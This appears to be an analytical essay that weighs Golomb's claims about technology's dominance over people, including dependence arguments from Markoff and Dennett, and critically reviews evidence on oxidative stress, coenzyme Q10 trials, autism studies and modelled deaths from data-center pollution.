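In her discussion of side effects, Golomb describes an onlooker who sees so many people servicing technology and wonders which side is the master. She admits that technology serves people in return. She also puts "its" in quotation marks when she writes that technology conducts "its" business.

The onlooker would have the same doubts about a dairy farm. The farmer gets up before dawn to feed the cows, cleans up after them, calls the vet when they're ill and can't easily take a holiday, while the cows do no chores. But the farmer decides which of them to breed and which to send to slaughter, and can sell the herd. To judge who is in control, it is more useful to ask who sets the aims and who can stop than to count hours of service.

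A person can depend on a machine without obeying it, as some people with pacemakers do. They can't stop using the device without risking death, and they need surgeons to service it. This dependence is serious if the device fails, but the pacemaker exists to keep the heart beating, which is what the wearer wants.

A firm that can't stop using a system has less power to object when the supplier raises the price or changes the product. The supplier, a company run by people, is therefore the first to gain power. Over time the firm may also choose aims that suit the system it already has. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* reports that military contractors said removing Claude from their processes would take months and would not be painless. The military still chose its own aims, though, and the contractors could eventually remove Claude.

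The same is true of most of Golomb's multitudes. A miner who digs up metal for phones takes orders from a mine manager, and if he can't quit, it's because he needs the wages. Her best answer would be that the managers can't stop either, because their competitors won't, which is how gradual disempowerment is supposed to work. She doesn't make that argument, and counting the people who service technology isn't a substitute for it.

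The technology reporter John Markoff asks almost the same question as Golomb in *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?* (2015). He recalls Hegel's idea that slavery dehumanizes the master as well as the slave, and says that the Romans let their Greek slaves think for them until those in power could no longer think independently. He offers no evidence for this history, but it shows a weakness in asking only who sets the aims and who can stop, because a Roman could dismiss his secretary at any time and still be helpless without him. Markoff sees the start of a similar dependence in people who rely on GPS and lose some of their ability to find their way, and in services that choose a restaurant or even a spouse.

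Markoff wants designers to build machines that act as colleagues, like a musical accompanist, instead of servants. In an interview for Whitman College's *Rise of the Robots*, he credited the computer scientist Alan Kay with the point that whether machines become slaves, masters or partners is a design question. That gives engineers the power. Markoff recalls that the economist Thorstein Veblen predicted about a century earlier that engineers would gain political power through industrial technology. That didn't happen, but Markoff suspects Veblen's prediction was just early.

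Daniel Dennett describes a process much like Golomb's but won't call the machine a master. In *The Singularity*, Dennett (2015) calls AI a "mindless slave" and fears that people will hand over control to it anyway, because each step makes sense on its own. The danger he sees is "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence." He thinks nobody should do long sums by hand when a calculator is available. Similarly, if a diagnostic program becomes more reliable than any doctor, he thinks using it will be a moral obligation, and a doctor who overrules it will risk a malpractice suit. Dennett sees nothing wrong with this as long as people don't credit the machines with understanding they lack and don't let their own skills decay, but he expects both conditions to be hard to meet.

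None of this meets Golomb's strict conditions: people give the authority away, the machine plans nothing and nobody has to die. Dennett nonetheless considers it more pressing than a takeover by superintelligence, so a danger can be urgent whether or not it is called domination. He and Golomb would disagree about machines that deserve people's trust. For Dennett, people are right to give authority to a program that really diagnoses better than doctors, at least in diagnosis. Golomb would presumably count it as another encroachment, because doctors who could be sued for disagreeing with the program would have lost much of their power to say no, however good its diagnoses were.

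## The claim that technology already harms human health

Golomb's medical argument doesn't require machines to have any authority, or even to be clever. It requires only that making and using them causes illness. She fits it into two paragraphs near the end of her answer on Edge, and it has five steps:

1. Making, distributing, using and discarding technology exposes people to toxic chemicals, and devices and their signals expose people to electromagnetic fields.
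2. These exposures contribute substantially to an "explosion" of oxidative stress.
3. Oxidative stress contributes to many illnesses, including cancer, obesity, autoimmune disease, autism and chronic multisymptom illness (long-lasting conditions with symptoms such as fatigue and pain across several systems of the body).
4. Autism and chronic multisymptom illness fall selectively on "the best and brightest", because well-connected, active brains need more energy.
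5. The rise of intelligent computers may therefore already have come at the cost of some of the most able people.

Golomb asserts the first three steps as fact without citing sources, though an essay of that length leaves little room for citations. She is more careful about the fourth. She writes that the illnesses "seem" to affect the gifted selectively, which she says others have also observed, and she introduces her explanation about energy with "I suggest". She also qualifies the conclusion with "may".

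Mitochondria, which produce most of a cell's usable energy, are vulnerable to the reactive molecules involved in oxidative stress. Damaged mitochondria supply less energy, and tissues that use a lot of it, such as brain and muscle, suffer first. Golomb extends this reasoning from tissues to people.

### Golomb's own studies

Golomb developed the theory mainly from Gulf War illness, a chronic condition that affects a quarter to a third of veterans of the 1991 war. She compared its symptoms, their timing and the veterans' known exposures with what one would expect if oxidative stress and mitochondrial damage were the cause, and concluded that they matched. She extended the idea to chronic fatigue syndrome, fibromyalgia and some cases of autism, and suggested that it mattered for civilians exposed to many such stressors. Her synthesis of existing evidence could show that the theory fits the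 illness, but other theories might fit too. She also started from wartime exposures, which provide little evidence about the effects of computers.

She has since found more direct support. In *Mitochondrial impairment but not peripheral inflammation predicts greater Gulf War illness severity*, Golomb, Sanchez Baez and colleagues (2023) tested how well mitochondria worked in muscle samples from 42 people. Mitochondrial impairment predicted the severity of Gulf War illness, but inflammation, which had been the leading explanation, did not. Other researchers have found more damage to mitochondrial DNA in ill veterans. Still, in *Dysregulation of lipid metabolism, energy production, and oxidative stress*, Davis, Higgs and colleagues describe the causes of Gulf War illness, chronic fatigue syndrome and fibromyalgia as largely unknown. Mitochondrial impairment could also be a result of being ill.

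Her evidence on autism is much thinner. *Assessing Bioenergetic Compromise in Autism Spectrum Disorder With 31P Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy* (Golomb, Erickson and colleagues, 2014) compared six autistic people aged 6 to 18 with six others of the same age and sex. The researchers used a scanner that detects phosphorus compounds, including phosphocreatine, which cells keep as a quick reserve of energy. They expected the autistic participants to have less phosphocreatine, more acidic muscle and a slower recovery after exercise.

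Muscle was more acidic in the autistic member of all six pairs. If chance alone decided each pair, all six would differ in the same direction about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶), just under the usual 5% threshold for significance. The other results mostly pointed the same way but were not significant on the test the researchers chose in advance. Phosphocreatine was lower in muscle in five of six pairs and in the front of the brain in three of four, and recovery was slower in all three pairs who finished the exercise. The researchers had to change their main outcomes because too few participants completed the brain scan and the exercise, and they did not correct for testing several outcomes.

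A bigger limitation is how they chose the autistic participants. All six had features that made doctors suspect mitochondrial trouble, such as developmental regression or poor muscle tone. The study could therefore support that suspicion, but it couldn't show that autistic people in general have an energy problem. Golomb and her colleagues acknowledged this and asked for a larger study of people not selected this way. They also didn't measure anyone's exposure to chemicals or electromagnetic fields.

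Other researchers have disagreed about whether mitochondrial dysfunction in autism extends to the brain. Corrigan, Shaw and colleagues (2012), in *Proton Magnetic Resonance Spectroscopy and MRI*, used a related kind of scan and found no evidence of it in the brains of autistic children. Rossignol and Frye, in *Substantial Problems with Measuring Brain Mitochondrial Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, questioned whether such scans can measure it well. If they can't, positive results are doubtful too, including the "compelling evidence" of metabolic dysfunction that Bradley Peterson of Columbia University reported in HMP Global Learning Network's *Mitochondrial Dysfunction Evident in Some Patients Wth Autism Spectrum Disorder*. Small samples have made the disagreement harder to settle. According to *Parsing the Heterogeneity of Brain Metabolic Disturbances in Autism Spectrum Disorder*,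 most earlier studies of this type had fewer than 20 participants.

### A treatment trial and its follow-ups

If failing mitochondria cause Gulf War illness, helping them should relieve it. In the trial Golomb reported in *Coenzyme Q10 benefits symptoms in Gulf War veterans* (2014), 46 veterans took either a placebo or 100 or 300 mg a day of coenzyme Q10, which mitochondria need to produce energy. Neither the veterans nor the researchers knew who was taking what. After about three and a half months, the supplement made no significant difference to the main outcome, which was how the veterans rated their own general health.

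The title refers to results from narrower comparisons. Among men, who made up 85% of the sample, those on 100 mg rated their health significantly better than those on the placebo. They also did better than those on 300 mg, which doesn't fit a simple account in which more help for the mitochondria means better health. Physical function improved on the lower dose, and 19 of 20 common symptoms changed in its favor. The researchers calculated that a result this lopsided had about a 1 in 25,000 probability of arising by chance. But that calculation treats the symptoms as independent, and a veteran who sleeps badly and hurts all over is likely to be tired and forgetful as well. If a few people in one group happened to have a good few months, many symptoms would improve together.

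A larger trial by another team has since been discouraging. *Coenzyme Q10 Phase III Trial in Gulf War Illness*, a post by Hutan, a moderator on a patients' forum, reviews the results from the trial registry. For six months, 51 veterans took ubiquinol, a form of coenzyme Q10, and 49 took a placebo. Scores on the main health questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 100, rose by 0.7 points with the supplement and 0.3 with the placebo. Symptoms improved a good deal in both groups, and very slightly more with the placebo. The team had to stop recruiting because of Covid-19. The trial also wasn't an exact repeat of Golomb's, because the dose was at least twice the one that had seemed to work in hers.

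Golomb is running such a trial herself. UC San Diego lists 192 planned participants, and BiotechHunter's *Coenzyme Q10 for Gulf War Illness* gives the trial's dates as September 2024 to December 2027. It uses the same brand of supplement as the earlier trial and includes the 100 mg dose. If the benefit reappears, her theory of Gulf War illness will look considerably stronger, but the claim that technology already harms human health will still need separate evidence.

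Golomb returned to related concerns in other years' answers for Edge. In 2012 she wrote about a toxic world. In Brockman's (2014) *What Scientific Idea Is Ready for Retirement?*, she chose psychogenic illness, the idea that bodily symptoms can originate in the mind. In 2017 she wrote about effect modification, in which the same exposure or treatment affects some people differently from others. These ideas are connected, because a study that averages over everyone may miss an exposure that harms only a vulnerable minority, and a doctor who has read the study may then tell a patient that the symptoms are psychological. But anyone who looks through enough subgroups will find one that seems to respond, so researchers have to name the vulnerable group in advance and test it again, as the new trial can do for the lower dose.

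### Chemicals, radio waves and the rise in autism

Toxic chemicals have the best evidence of harm among the exposures Golomb lists, and electronic waste is the clearest example. In poorer countries, some people make a living by burning cables for the copper and taking circuit boards apart by hand, which exposes them and their children to lead and other poisons. Lead damages children's developing brains. This supports her claim that discarding technology can make people ill, but the victims are mostly poor people who live or work near the waste and had little say in who bought the devices.

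Golomb lists electromagnetic fields alongside toxic chemicals, but the grouping is questionable. The radio waves from a phone carry too little energy to break chemical bonds. At high intensity they heat tissue, which exposure limits are mainly meant to prevent. Researchers dispute whether weaker exposure causes oxidative stress by some other mechanism, and experiments on cells and animals have given inconsistent results. Even a reliable effect in cultured cells would be far from proof that phones contribute substantially to cancer or autism. Golomb gives no dose at which she expects harm, so it is hard to say what result would contradict her claim.

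Golomb's claim of an "explosion" of oxidative stress also requires measurements over time, and she offers none. Rising autism diagnoses can't replace them. Doctors now apply the diagnosis more broadly and look for it more actively, so diagnoses would have risen even if autism had not become more common. Some of the rise could still be real. To attribute that part to technology, researchers would need to show that more heavily exposed children were more likely to be autistic, after allowing for differences in family background and access to doctors.

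### The best and brightest

Golomb supports her suggestion about gifted people by saying that the brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its oxygen and 50% of its glucose. The oxygen figure is standard. The glucose figure is reasonable for someone who is resting and hasn't eaten for a while, because the rest of the body then burns mostly fat while the brain keeps using glucose. It is too high after a meal or during exercise, when muscles take up much more glucose.

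These figures compare the brain with the rest of the body, so they don't show that a physicist's brain uses more energy than a bus driver's. Even if it did, the physicist would be at greater risk only if the supply of energy hadn't grown along with the demand. A more active brain might also have more mitochondria, just as a trained runner's leg muscles do.

Autism is also a poor example of an illness that disproportionately affects gifted people. Some autistic people are exceptionally able, but a substantial minority, whom Golomb's argument leaves out, have an intellectual disability. Her impression could reflect which patients doctors happen to see. Well-educated people are more likely to research their symptoms, find a specialist and keep going after several doctors have told them nothing is wrong. Her new trial accepts only veterans who rate their health before the war as "very good" or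 "excellent". This is a sensible way to exclude other causes, but anyone who looked only at the participants would conclude that Gulf War illness strikes the healthiest soldiers. To test her suggestion fairly, researchers would need to measure intelligence in a large group of people before any of them became ill, then record who did.

### Deaths from data-center pollution

Golomb's broader claim that technology can unintentionally harm people doesn't depend on her arguments about the gifted or radio waves. Air pollution from data centers is one example that researchers can measure. The fuel-burning power plants and generators that supply them emit fine particles, as well as gases that form more particles in the air. These particles raise the risk of death from heart and lung disease, and researchers think oxidative stress is one of the mechanisms.

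The best-known national estimate comes from *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), originally titled *The Unpaid Toll*. The paper divided the United States into 14 electricity regions and worked out what share of each region's electricity went to data centers. It assigned that share of the power plants' pollution to the data centers and added an estimate for diesel backup generators, assuming that these emit 10% of what their permits allow. It then used an Environmental Protection Agency model to estimate where the pollution would travel and how many people it would harm.

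Models of this kind use a simple formula for deaths. If $N$ people in a county would normally die in a year, and data centers add $\Delta$ micrograms of fine particles to each cubic meter of air, the number of deaths due to the added particles is about

$$N\,(1 - e^{-\beta\Delta})$$

where $\beta$ comes from long-term studies of people in more and less polluted places. Han and colleagues used a low value of 0.00639 and a high one of 0.01133. For a county with 10,000 deaths a year and an extra 0.05 micrograms, that gives between three and six deaths. Nobody could pick out those people from the death certificates. The totals become noticeable only because small increases reach millions of people.

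Two later papers approached the question differently. *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated which power plants meet the demand from data centers and tracked the pollution with a detailed model of atmospheric chemistry. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) used records for about 2,800 data centers and expressed the harm in dollars.

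| Estimate | Year | Sources of pollution | Deaths per year in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 2023 | Grid electricity and backup generators | 433 (range 320–546) |
| Han and colleagues | 2028, projected | Grid electricity and backup generators | 705 with low growth, 1,262 with high growth |
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | Grid electricity | 650: 513 from fine particles, 137 from ozone |
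| Muller | 2025 | Grid electricity | About 460, from $4.59 billion in damage at $10 million per death |

The estimates are all in the hundreds of deaths a year, but they differ more than their stated ranges suggest. For grid electricity alone in 2023, Han and colleagues' range ends at 508, well below Chen and colleagues' total of 650. Each range covers only some of the uncertainty, and the choice of which power plants to count can matter as much as the medical evidence. Han and colleagues' projections for 2028 start from emissions forecasts based on the regulations of May 2018, and they leave out the manufacture of chips and servers, including the factories that Golomb had in mind.

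Han and colleagues call the national burden modest, at about 1.3% of the health costs of burning fuel in power plants, factories and buildings in 2023. But the burden is much heavier in some places than in others. Several counties in West Virginia are among the worst affected, partly because coal plants there supply data centers in Virginia.

Most of this isn't due to AI, since data centers also store photographs, process payments and stream films. Muller uses an estimate that AI accounts for 15% of their energy, which would make it responsible for roughly 70 of the 460 deaths, and calls the calculation provisional. Cryptocurrency mining used more, at 20%, though AI's share has probably grown since. Muller also finds that if AI raised GDP by half a percent, the damage from AI, including its effect on the climate, would equal only 2.4% of the gains. That is a good argument that AI is worth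 having overall, but the people who breathe the pollution don't necessarily get the gains.

At one site, there is no need to separate AI from everything else. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, studied the gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, that power Colossus 2, an AI data center owned by SpaceXAI. They used satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that turbines produce, to compare April to July 2026 with the same days and hours in the previous two years. The amount over the site had risen by about half, the most unusual increase at any of 656 urban locations in the country since 2020. The increase grew as the company added turbines, and it extended downwind. Two nearby power plants emitted far too little of the gas to explain it.

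The satellites measured the gas, but the death estimates again come from models. Qiang and colleagues estimate about 4.4 deaths a year, or 8.5 if they use a more recent study of how particles affect mortality. They count only deaths from particles that form from the turbines' nitrogen oxides, and leave out soot, ozone and childhood asthma, so the full harm is probably greater. About 82% of the estimated deaths occur outside Mississippi, the state that allowed the turbines.

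About 116,000 people live where nitrogen dioxide increased most. Three-quarters of them are Black and 27% are below the poverty line, both well above the figures for the surrounding counties. The nearest official monitor is 25 km away, where the satellite data showed no detectable change. This is closer to the unnoticed harm Golomb feared than anything in her argument about gifted brains, though the people affected are not the ones she expected.

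The remedy is an ordinary catalytic filter. Turbines without one produced about 98% of the nitrogen oxides, and Mississippi didn't require filters because it classed the turbines as temporary. Qiang and colleagues calculate that filters on new turbines would prevent damage worth about one and a half times their cost over 30 years. During one temporary stay at a site, a turbine's filter would cost more than the damage it prevented, so a regulator who looks at one site at a time has a reason not to require filters.
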